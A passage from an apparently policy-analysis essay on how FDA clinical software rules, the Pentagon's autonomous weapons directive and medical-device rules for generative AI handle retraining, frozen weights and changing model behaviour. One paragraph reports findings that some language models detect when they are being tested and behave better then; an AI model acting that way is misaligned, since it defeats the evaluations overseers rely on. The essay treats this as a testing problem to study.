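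The critics are right about the evidence, but that doesn't show that Congress misunderstood machine learning. The word "basis" suits software that applies guidelines, which the Act gives as an example of the information such software uses. A drafter who understood trained models might still have wanted an exemption that most of them would fail. The doubtful assumption is that a clinician who can review the reasons for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong.

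### Testing the clinician and the software together

A rule based on measured performance would first require the developer to test the model on new patients from the kinds of hospital that will use it. For the muscle-damage model, about 75 of every 1,000 patients with a predicted risk near 7.5% should develop muscle damage. The developer should report the observed rate separately for groups such as older patients and those with kidney disease.

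The developer would then compare clinicians working with and without the software, and report how often they accept correct outputs and how often they reject wrong ones. A single accuracy figure would hide the pattern that Prinster and colleagues found. The trial would need about 385 wrong outputs to measure the rejection rate to within five percentage points, and more if each clinician judged several of them. A model that is wrong 10% of the time would produce that many in about 3,850 ordinary cases. Researchers can use fewer cases by including extra errors, as Jabbour and colleagues did, although clinicians who see many errors may become unusually suspicious.

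This rule would make explanations optional. A developer could include them if the trial showed they helped, and should leave them out if they made clinicians accept more wrong outputs. The developer would also repeat the tests on each retrained version, and a change control plan could set out those tests in advance.

Demanding such a trial for the simvastatin alert would be wasteful. It is enough to check the rule against the label and confirm that the warning appears. The amount of evidence should depend on how much harm a wrong output could do and how much the software does on its own. The FDA proposed a similar scale for generative AI in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the idea but asks for refinements.

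Hospitals that build their own models might need a different arrangement. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed a separate legal framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. These hospitals have the patients and clinicians that such trials require, but someone outside the team that built the model should check the results.

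Congress would have to amend the Act to make measured performance a condition of the exemption. The FDA could probably act sooner on single risk scores. They are still legally devices, so the agency could limit its non-enforcement policy to developers who publish results from both tests.

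## Operating states and reprogramming in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its first edition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve most such weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding, and the directive sets out how the armed forces must test them. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the first edition that January and kept this basic approach.

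Even people inside the Pentagon misread the directive. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which Gregory Allen wrote in 2022 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, quotes an army colonel who believed that a human had to authorise every attack. Neither edition of the directive requires this. Yet in June 2026 a defence official claimed, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

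Both editions of the directive also treat a weapon as a machine with a list of states, and the 2023 edition adds the assumption that engineers can quickly correct a weapon's behaviour by reprogramming it. These assumptions suit many weapons but fit learned components poorly.

### A gun with four modes

Suppose the airfield's anti-drone gun has four modes. In safe mode, it cannot fire. In search mode, the radar scans the sky and the classifier labels each object. If the label is "drone", the gun switches to track mode and follows the object. Once the object is in range, the gun switches to engage mode and fires.

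| From | To safe | To search | To track | To engage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Stays | Yes, when the operator activates the gun | No | No |
| Search | Yes, on the operator's command | Stays | Yes, when the classifier outputs "drone" | No |
| Track | Yes, on the operator's command | Yes, if the gun loses the object | Stays | Yes, when the object is in range |
| Engage | Yes, on the operator's command | Yes, after firing | No | Stays |

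Engineers call this a finite-state machine. It is always in one of a limited number of states, and fixed rules determine which it can enter next. The table is its state transition matrix, and testers can check all 16 cells. If an update accidentally let the gun go straight from safe to engage, one "No" would become a "Yes", and testing that cell would reveal the fault.

The 2012 directive was meant to catch such changes. If developers changed a weapon after its initial operational testing, they had to run regression tests, which check whether a change has caused faults in existing functions. These tests had to identify any new operating states and any changes in the state transition matrix. Each new or revised state then needed further testing, and a changed matrix could require retesting the whole weapon.

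The 2023 edition relaxed the wording. Tests must still identify new operating states, but the requirement to identify changes in the state transition matrix became one to identify "other relevant changes". If the matrix changes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees the Pentagon's operational testing, may still order a test of the whole weapon. Both editions define "operating state" and "state transition matrix" in the same words.

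### The same matrix after retraining

Because the gun misses too many drones, engineers retrain the classifier in the laboratory. They get the same weights the gun learned in the field in the earlier example: −0.7 for the constant, 1.0 for speed and −0.6 for flutter. The civilian paraglider, with speed 1 and flutter 0, now has a sum of 0.3, so the gun switches from search to track and, once the paraglider is in range, from track to engage.

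The gun can still switch from search to track when the classifier outputs "drone", but the retrained classifier produces that output for different objects. Testers who compared the matrices from before and after retraining would find them identical.

Both editions of the directive would still require some testing of the retrained gun, because they call for tests after "any further changes" to show that critical safety features still work. But it is unclear what these tests should look for. The gun could pass a test of its off switch and safe mode and still fire at the paraglider. A careful tester might argue that search mode is now a "revised" operating state because the gun reacts differently in it, and the directive would then require tests of how the gun behaves in that mode. That reading is sensible, but neither edition defines "revised".

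### When the state is a vector

The glossary defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A vector here is a list of values, so the state could include much more than the gun's mode. The number of states grows quickly as testers add to the list:

| What the state includes | Number of states | Cells in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| The mode | 4 | 16 |
| The mode and ten yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the data link works | 4,096 | About 17 million |
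| All of these and three readings with 100 levels each, such as the barrel's direction | About 4.1 billion | About 1.7 × 10^19 |

Checking the largest matrix at a million cells per second would take about 530,000 years, and that matrix doesn't include anything the radar detects. If the matrix also included the weights, every retraining would produce an entirely new set of states, and the directive would require testing each one.

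As with the collision avoidance networks, engineers could prove some facts, such as that the gun never fires in safe mode, without listing every state. But they could not prove that it never tracks a paraglider unless somebody first defined a paraglider in terms of radar readings or camera pixels.

A matrix that includes the effects of retraining is too large for testers to check, so they will probably use a smaller one that leaves those effects out.

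### Editing a rule and retraining a model

The 2023 directive introduced two requirements for rapid reprogramming. Tests of weapons with AI must confirm that "their autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before any weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must also verify that tests have shown it can be reprogrammed fast enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors" discovered later. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 edition, welcomes the flexibility to deal with failures discovered during operations.

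The phrase "reprogrammed on new input data" combines two different activities, editing a program's instructions and retraining a model's weights.

Some autonomous weapons can use new data without any training. Allen describes the Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone that circles and attacks radars whose signals match a library on board. If an enemy introduces a new radar, engineers can add its signal to the library. The American armed forces have long called such updates to electronic warfare equipment "reprogramming", and the directive's drafters may have taken the word from there. The new entry affects how the drone responds to matching signals, so testers know where to look for side effects.

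The gun's engineers could also correct the paraglider error by adding a rule that makes the gun ignore anything slower than 1.2, or by retraining the classifier. One training step on the paraglider, with the usual learning rate of 0.1, changes the weights from −0.7, 1.0 and −0.6 to −0.9, 0.8 and −0.6.

| Object (speed, flutter) | Before the correction | With the new rule | After retraining on the paraglider |
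|---|---|---|---|
| Paraglider (1, 0) | 0.3, wrong | Ignored, right | −0.1, right |
| Slow drone (1.1, 0) | 0.4, right | Ignored, wrong | −0.02, wrong |
| Object B, a drone (2, 1) | 0.7, right | 0.7, right | 0.1, right |
| Fast drone with vibrating wings (3, 3) | 0.5, right | 0.5, right | −0.3, wrong |

Both corrections make the gun miss some drones. Anyone who reads the new rule can see that the gun will miss slow ones. The retrained gun also misses the fast drone, which differs from the paraglider in both speed and flutter. The training step lowered every object's sum by 0.2 plus 0.2 times its speed, so it lowered the sums of the fastest objects most, even though the engineers were correcting a mistake about a slow one.

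Retraining can still be the better method. Engineers who trained on all four objects could find weights that label every one correctly, such as −1.05, 1.0 and −0.6. Those weights would also stop the gun from firing at the gull from the earlier example (speed 2, flutter 2), because the gull's sum would fall from 0.1 to −0.25. A minimum speed high enough to exclude the gull would also make the gun ignore object B, a drone that flies at the same speed. But the engineers need the fast drone in their data, and they are more likely to leave out such cases when they are in a hurry.

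Testing may also take much longer than training. Suppose engineers can retrain the gun's classifier overnight. By the 3/n rule, they need about 1,000 tests without an error to show that it wrongly fires at fewer than 0.3% of civilian aircraft. If they have no suitable recordings and can run 50 test flights a day, the tests take 20 days. An army that counted only the training time would understate how long the correction takes.

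The directive requires both fast corrections and tests after a change, but it does not specify which takes priority when commanders want the new version urgently. Tests before fielding can show only that engineers corrected the faults they practised on, not that they will be able to correct "any" unintended behaviour, because some of it will be behaviour nobody has imagined.

### In defence of the 2023 text

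Mode logic still describes much weapon software well. A weapon with a learned detector usually has a safe mode, an off switch and rules about when it may fire, and a fault in any of these could kill people. Testers should therefore keep checking the matrix, even though it provides little information about the detector.

Other parts of the 2023 directive suit machine learning better. Before approving a weapon for service, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in its environment, use and "data inputs" that could cause failures. For the gun, that would include the October gulls, which make a frozen classifier less accurate without changing its weights or modes. Once a weapon is in service, the armed forces must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. Scharre connects this requirement with the brittleness of AI systems, and he attributes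 a new clause on transparency to the rise of deep learning since 2012. The 2023 drafters therefore probably knew about neural networks.

The edition also requires a new senior review if a modified weapon differs so much from the approved one that the old approval no longer covers it. The relevant differences are in algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. Scharre calls this requirement a "particularly consequential addition".

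The revised directive partly answers Allen's criticism of the 2012 edition, which did not explain how officials should treat retrained models. Allen had asked whether a weapon would have to repeat the senior review every time its model was retrained. If so, he warned, an already formidable process could become an insurmountable obstacle, and an army that couldn't retrain quickly might keep using a model that no longer suited the battlefield. He proposed that reviewers approve the procedures for collecting new training data and testing updates, and specify in advance which new features would require another review. His proposal resembles the predetermined change control plan that the FDA uses for medical devices.

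The 2023 directive did not adopt that proposal, and it never mentions retraining. Its text supports either answer to whether the retrained gun has the same "algorithm" as before. The algorithm could count as the same because it still multiplies three inputs by three weights and adds the results, or as different because the gun now fires at paragliders. The second reading is better if the purpose is to control what the weapon does. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon refused to discuss how it reviews particular weapons, so public practice does not settle the question.

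The gun might not need a senior review in any case. The directive exempts weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people and a human operator can stop them. An airfield gun with an attentive operator would qualify. The exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use the weapon, and they would still intend to use the retrained gun against drones. The directive's testing rules would apply, but the senior officials might never hear about the new version.

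The state-machine clauses of 2012 were not a mistake under the four conditions for a distorted requirement, because they suited most weapon software of the time. The case against the 2023 edition is stronger, because its drafters kept the clauses after learned detectors had become common. Still, a better-informed drafter would probably also have kept the tests of modes, while adding a test of what the detector recognises. The reprogramming requirements are harder to judge, because "reprogrammed" may be a loose word for retraining, and quick updates are useful on a battlefield whatever the drafters believed about software. The best evidence that they misunderstood machine learning is the expectation that engineers can quickly correct any unwanted behaviour, which is more plausible for code than for learned weights.

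### The 2026 revision

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle, although the 2012 edition had already required the department to reissue, cancel or recertify it within five years.

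The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for testing and for systems that are reliable and controllable. It doesn't mention operating states or reprogramming, but it requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Under that rule, a supplier could not send the gun a substantially retrained classifier unannounced, though someone would still have to decide which changes to the weights are material.

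Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops, and asked the Pentagon how the new edition would prevent friendly fire. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that his team had written it to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the armed forces to put reliability first.

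It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline, so the 2023 edition may still be in force. It is also unclear whether its clauses on states and reprogramming will survive. Meanwhile, the department is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the department wants a new command for these weapons to begin operating by October 2027.

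The clauses do survive in a Senate bill. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) proposed turning much of the directive into law, often in the same words.

| Subject | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | Coons and Reed's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| New operating states | Regression tests must identify them | Tests must identify them | Tests must identify them |
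| Changed transition matrix | Regression tests must identify it, and it may lead to a test of the whole weapon | May lead to a test of the whole weapon | May lead to a test of the whole weapon |
| Rapid reprogramming on new data | No requirement | Tests must confirm it | Tests must confirm it |
| Monitoring of data inputs | No requirement | In place before fielding | In place before fielding |
| Approval of modified versions | No specific rule | New review if the differences are substantial | "Substantially similar" versions keep their approval, which lasts three years |

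The bill would therefore write the old uncertainty about retraining into law. If the army retrained the gun every month, a single three-year approval could cover 36 versions, provided each counted as "substantially similar". The operative clauses do not specify whether the weights, the design or the gun's targets must be similar. The time limit is still an improvement, because it would force a new review even if no single update seemed large enough to require one.

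The bill also extends the state-machine clauses to other military uses of AI. A program that analyses personnel records has no search or engage mode, so its testers would have to invent a list of states or decide that the clauses do not apply. But the bill's testing rules cover fewer weapons than the directive's, because they apply only to systems under the bill's general policy, which exempts supervised weapons that intercept sudden attacks by drones or missiles. Only the directive would then require testing of the airfield gun, assuming the new edition keeps its testing rules.

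The Senate Armed Services Committee included similar provisions in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the draft "largely tracks" the proposal by Coons and Reed and includes criteria for testing, so the clauses on states and reprogramming are probably in it too. The committee added a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could help engineers find the cases that a retrained model gets wrong. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that the tests took place, but the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two thirds.

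The full Senate had not yet taken up the defence bill when NOTUS reported on it in June. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House committee's version would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning.

### Rules for a retrained weapon

A retraining rule should count any change in the weights as a change to the weapon, even if its modes stay the same. Checksums would show which version of the weights each unit has.

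The developer should then run the old and new versions on the same recordings and list every object on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 40 of 10,000 recordings, and the new version corrects 30 errors but makes ten new ones, all involving paragliders. Overall accuracy would rise by 0.2 percentage points despite the new problem with paragliders, which people could find by examining the 40 recordings individually.

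This is a form of regression testing, which the 2012 directive required by name. The 2023 edition instead calls for the "best-available" methods. Scharre points out that this gives testers flexibility in a fast-moving field. That flexibility is useful, but comparing versions of a system is too important to leave optional.

Testers could also replace each "Yes" in the transition matrix with rates for different kinds of object. For example, the search-to-track cell might record that the old version tracked none of 200 test paragliders and the new version tracked 150. These rates come from a sample, so they can't show what the gun would do with every object, but they would show a change that doesn't appear in the original matrix.

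Civilian objects need a separate test with its own pass mark, such as no wrong decisions to fire on 3,000 representative civilian aircraft. Reviewers could approve this procedure once, as Allen suggested, instead of repeating the senior review after every update. A new review would be necessary if the gun failed the civilian test, or if the army wanted to attack a new type of target or moved the gun to surroundings the tests did not cover.

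The rule should also set separate time limits for stopping a dangerous behaviour and for correcting it. Operators should be able to switch off the gun, restrict it or return it to an earlier version within minutes. The limit for correcting the model should allow enough time for all the required tests. Before the gun is fielded, testers could rehearse the whole process by leaving all paragliders out of the training data, reporting the resulting fault to the engineers and timing how long the engineers take to produce a version that passes every test.

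In the meantime, the army could use the minimum-speed rule, provided someone had tested it and the commander knew the gun would ignore slow drones.

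## Frozen weights and changing behaviour in language models

People who know that most learned systems do not rewrite themselves often picture a deployed model as a fixed function, because its weights are frozen. This picture is accurate and useful for the airfield gun, because its classifier takes only a speed and a flutter reading as input. It is also accurate for most language models, but less useful to an assessor, because other software assembles the model's input and the user may see only a small part of it.

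A language model takes a piece of text and calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software around the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. A doctor may type one line into a clinical assistant, but the starting text, called the prompt, can also contain the manufacturer's instructions, earlier messages, notes about the doctor and pages of medical guidelines. A change to any of these can change the answer.

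### One patient, two answers

In an invented example, a hospital's assistant answers questions about antibiotics. A doctor asks whether a patient with a bladder infection can take nitrofurantoin, which works less well when the kidneys filter poorly. The patient's kidney function is 50 on the usual scale. The software searches the hospital's document store for relevant passages and copies them into the prompt, a technique called retrieval. It finds a guideline that advises against the drug below 60, and the assistant suggests a different antibiotic.

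That evening a pharmacist replaces the guideline with a new edition that lowers the limit to 45. The next morning the doctor asks the same question about the same patient, and the assistant recommends nitrofurantoin, although a checksum would show that its weights have not changed.

The hospital wanted this change, and retrieval was a good way to make it. Retraining the model on the new guideline would have taken longer and might have changed its answers on other subjects. But if the pharmacist adds the new edition without deleting the old one, two doctors could get opposite advice about the same patient, because a question about "renal impairment" might retrieve the old limit and a question about "poor kidney function" the new one.

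The FDA's 2019 definition of "locked" requires the same result each time for the same input, and no change with use. Whether the assistant meets the first condition depends on what counts as the input. If it is the doctor's question, the assistant is not locked, because the same question produced two answers. If it is the whole prompt, the model may well be locked, because the prompt contained a different guideline each day. The update came from a pharmacist, so the assistant did not change "with use" in the ordinary sense.

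Both readings are defensible, but the doctor acts on the assistant's advice and never sees the model on its own. A regulator checking whether last year's test results still apply should therefore examine the whole assistant, including its documents.

### Prompts, memory, tools and providers

A model with frozen weights can perform a new task when its prompt includes examples, an ability researchers call in-context learning. A manufacturer might include a few patients' messages labelled "urgent" or "routine", and the model will usually label the next message in the same way. If someone changes the examples, the model may label the same message differently.

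A much simpler program shows how a language model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. The program finds the example most like a new object and copies that example's label. If its examples are a drone with speed 3 and flutter 1 and a bird with speed 1 and flutter 2, it labels object B, with speed 2 and flutter 1, as a drone, because B is closer to the drone. If someone adds a heron with speed 2 and flutter 1.2, labelled as a bird, the same program labels B as a bird. A language model does something far more complicated with the examples it is given, but its output depends on them too.

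Instructions can have similarly wide effects. If the manufacturer adds "refer the patient to a specialist when in doubt" because of one bad answer about heart drugs, the assistant may also refer more patients with sore throats.

Some products save notes from one conversation and insert them into later prompts. Suppose a doctor mentions on Monday that most of the ward's patients are frail and need low doses. On Friday, the saved note might lower the dose that the assistant suggests for a healthy 30-year-old. This assistant does change with use, and it shares the main drawback of online learning because it was tested before it had saved any notes. But staff can read the notes and delete a bad one, whereas nobody could find Monday's remark in updated weights.

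A model can also use tools, such as a calculator or a laboratory database, and their results go into the prompt. Suppose the laboratory adopts a new formula for estimating kidney function, and the patient's figure falls from 50 to 44. The assistant advises against nitrofurantoin again, although the patient, the guideline and the model have not changed.

Many manufacturers' software sends each prompt to a model run by an outside provider, which may replace the model without changing its name or telling the manufacturer. The weights then change, but the manufacturer cannot detect this with a checksum because it does not have the file.

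### Randomness, and what remains without it

The software usually picks each token partly at random, in a process called sampling. The model gives every candidate token a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its score / T) ÷ the sum of e^(score / T) over all candidates.

T is the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of token. If the only candidates are "suitable", with a score of 2, and "unsuitable", with a score of 1, the software picks "suitable" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

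In practice, a language model with frozen weights often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test of a large Qwen model at that setting. The model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

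Rounding can make a model with frozen weights respond differently to the same prompt if the order of its additions changes. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,234 to 1,230, so adding 4 to 1,230 twice leaves it at 1,230. If the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and then 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem, and a tiny difference is enough to change the choice between two tokens with almost equal scores. The model then chooses every later token based on a different text.

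Thinking Machines Lab traced the differences between answers to the way a server groups users' requests. The server processes several requests together in a batch, and its software splits up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch, which varies with how busy the service is. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order. When the lab rewrote the relevant routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

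This is why people can correctly describe the same frozen model as either deterministic or non-deterministic. The server would give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but a doctor cannot control what other users ask.

The experiment used one prompt and one model, and both versions of the birthplace are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. A change in wording does not always change the advice. However, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, or the number or version of the processors, can also affect accuracy. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are especially vulnerable, because an early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

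Repeatable answers are slower to produce. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best repeatable version. The option is becoming easier to use. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building it into SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. Repeatability helps investigators reproduce a bad answer, but it does not improve the answer.

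### Why one run of a test is not enough

Suppose engineers ask the assistant 100 questions, once each, and five answers are wrong. The assistant may always get those five questions wrong, or it may have a 5% chance of getting any question wrong. The engineers cannot tell which from one run, but they probably can from a second. If the same five errors return, they should look for a fault in the documents or in how the model handles those subjects. If the errors are mostly on different questions, chance is the more likely cause, and the software could generate three answers and return the majority answer. If errors are independent, that would cut the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%, but it would not help with questions the assistant always gets wrong.

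Detecting rare but dangerous answers takes many more repetitions. If the assistant recommends a harmful dose in 5% of its answers to a certain question, engineers must ask that question 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

Repeating a test does not help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Researchers have found that some language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they do. A frozen model can do this because the clues, such as an artificial scenario, are in the prompt. Its test results are then weak evidence of how it will respond to prompts that do not look like tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this makes testing before release less reliable.

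### The FDA's view of generative devices

In November 2024 the FDA asked a committee of outside advisers how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA's briefing, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), recognises that such a device may give different outputs for the same input. It also divides foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build products, into "locked" and "unlocked". A footnote treats "unlocked model" and "continual machine learning" as interchangeable. By that definition the antibiotic assistant is locked, however often the pharmacist changes its documents.

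The briefing also states that the agency had not yet authorised any unlocked AI device, so at that date no authorised device learned in service. According to MedTech Dive, none of the nearly 1,000 AI devices authorised by then used generative AI either.

A generative product can exceed its purpose without any change to its parts. The briefing gives the example of an app that lists known interactions between a herb and a drug. A generative version might also suggest a different herb and drug, which is treatment advice its maker never intended it to give.

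The old picture of software that changes itself also reappeared. In a question to its advisory committee, reproduced in the *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the FDA stated that many generative devices "will undergo continuous adjustment" based on local data and user interactions. That could refer to memory and retrieval, or to weights that keep changing. The law firm Hogan Lovells was more explicit, defining generative AI as AI that "continuously learns in the field". This definition is wrong because a model with frozen weights can generate text.

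The committee's advice did not depend on that picture. It wanted manufacturers to measure how repeatable a device's outputs are, disclose whether the underlying models are locked, and monitor the device in use. It added that users may need to know they might not get the same output twice. The committee met again in November 2025, this time on generative devices for mental health.

The following month the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their medication. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation, while a locked, deterministic algorithm calculates insulin adjustments under a plan set by the patient's doctor. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists the app as a drug dose calculator. This design keeps random variation out of the calculation, but not out of the rest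 of the device. If a patient reports a blood sugar of 115 and the language model records 150, the algorithm will calculate the dose from 150.

### From the model to the configuration

The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026 gives a fuller account of how a generative device can change, listing its models, prompts, retrieval strategies, guardrails and other components (summarised in Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The paper proposes evaluating the finished product "as configured and intended to be deployed", rather than the foundation model alone (quoted in Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). The pharmacist changed the documents but not the retrieval strategy, so any eventual rule should name documents explicitly.

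The paper also acknowledges that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual tests on a representative sample, so it proposes ten areas for testing instead. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists them, and one covers repeated runs, rephrased questions, the order of the inputs and long conversations. Rephrased questions could have exposed the hospital's two conflicting guidelines. The FDA paper also proposes "shadow deployment", in which the device runs on real cases but its answers do not affect care. This would also make it harder for a model to tell a test from ordinary use.

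After any component changes, the manufacturer could repeat the original tests and compare the results. A predetermined change control plan might cover some changes, but Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that manufacturers may struggle to specify changes to a generative device in advance. For documents, a plan could specify the procedure for replacing them instead of their content. The hospital cannot predict what next year's antibiotic guideline will recommend, but it can commit to removing the old edition and running certain tests before the new one takes effect.

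Changes by an outside provider are harder to control. The FDA asks how manufacturers can detect and respond to them, and according to Covington, its paper gives contracts and technical controls as examples. The agency also suggests that providers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates. The manufacturer would remain responsible for the finished device, and this option would not help it much if its provider chose not to file.

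The most contentious idea is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared, strongly supports this. It argues that a study before release measures only one version of the model on one group of patients, and that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. The argument is sound but incomplete. Monitoring finds many errors only after patients have been exposed to them, so accepting more uncertainty is more reasonable for an app that explains a diet than for one that adjusts insulin.

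By early November the paper had drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

### Defence and aviation

The Pentagon's test manual for AI-enabled systems leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them "mature". Because the exclusion doesn't depend on whether a system changes in service, it also covers a drone controller that engineers trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator before freezing its weights.

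Leaving these systems out is more honest than applying unsuitable rules to them. The measures that DoD requires, such as the share of correct classifications, work for a detector that labels an object "drone" or "bird", but not for a paragraph of advice, which can be partly right. However, the exclusion does not forbid buying a language model, and the manual has no specific procedure for testing one that a unit uses to summarise intelligence reports.

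The manual tells testers to plan for "hallucinations", which its glossary defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content, even though these are mainly a problem of the systems it excludes. It also warns about "stochastic" behaviour, giving the example that repeated training runs on the same data can produce different models. Testers who follow that example would compare several trained models but might never check whether one model gives different answers to the same question. Other provisions would transfer well to language models, such as keeping records of data and model versions and being able to return to an earlier version.

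Aviation's documents from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern models other than language models. The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE covers only supervised models, whereas developers usually train a language model in several stages, often including reinforcement learning. EASA's June 2026 draft extended its guidance to reinforcement learning, but accepting a training method does not settle who may change a prompt or a document store. The FAA's distinction between learned and learning AI has a similar gap. For example, an assistant for mechanics that has frozen weights and searches an airline's repair manuals is learned AI if only the weights count, but its advice changes with every new edition of a manual.

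Airlines already use this kind of arrangement. They normally replace the navigation database in an aircraft's flight computer every 28 days without getting the software reapproved, because separate rules govern the quality of the data. The comparison is limited because a flight computer uses each entry in a fixed way, while a language model may combine two passages into advice that neither contains.

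### Controlling the whole configuration

A rule for systems like the antibiotic assistant should treat everything that can affect an answer as part of the approved version.

| Component | What to record | When to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, with a checksum if the manufacturer holds the weights | Before any replacement |
| Instructions and examples | The full text | After any edit |
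| Documents | A dated copy of the store and the search settings | When a document is added, replaced or removed |
| Memory | Every saved note and its source | At fixed intervals, with realistic notes in place |
| Tools | The version of each tool, and its units and formulas | When a tool or its data source changes |
| Sampling and server | The temperature, software and type of processor | When any of these changes |

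The software should store the prompt and a reference to this record with every answer, under the same protection as other patient data. An investigator could then see which guideline the doctor's answer was based on. The record also shows what to undo, since returning to last month's model would not help if the fault came from a saved note, and returning to last month's documents could bring back an outdated limit.

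Running every test after each new document would be impractical for a hospital that updates its store daily. The manufacturer could instead keep a fixed set of safety questions and add some for each change. For the nitrofurantoin guideline, testers would ask about patients with kidney function of 40, 44, 46, 50, 59, 61 and 80, using several wordings and repeating each question. The advice should change for 46, 50 and 59 and stay the same for the others. If it changes for the patient at 44, the testers have found an error before a doctor can act on it.

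If an outside provider runs the model, the contract should keep the version fixed and require notice before any replacement. The manufacturer can also rerun a test every night to catch unannounced changes, as Innolitics proposed in 2024. Such a test should not rely on long answers matching word for word. In the Feynman experiment, two answers picked at random from the unchanged model would have matched less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, however, so a test that asks only for a drug name or a numerical limit would raise fewer false alarms.

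If the manufacturer tested the assistant on questions about adults, a nightly test cannot show that doctors have started asking it about children. Someone has to look at real use to find that out. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that the FDA gave a similar warning in its 2025 request for comments, saying that static benchmarks do not effectively predict how devices behave in changing conditions. Each month, independent clinicians could review a random sample of the assistant's answers and every answer that a doctor reported as wrong. They should also see the retrieved passages, because an answer can follow a guideline faithfully and still be wrong if the software retrieved an old edition.

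## How these pictures get into rules and why they stay

Drafters rarely record how they think a learned system works. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of the public and definitions of AI in policy documents, but neither is a good substitute for asking the drafters.

### What people think a chatbot does

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. They weighted the sample to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Punya Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the published data. One question asked what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a prompt:

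| Answer | Share | Closest picture |
|---|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | A lookup table |
| It guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% | Roughly correct |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | A program of written rules |
| A person in the background writes each answer | 6% | None |

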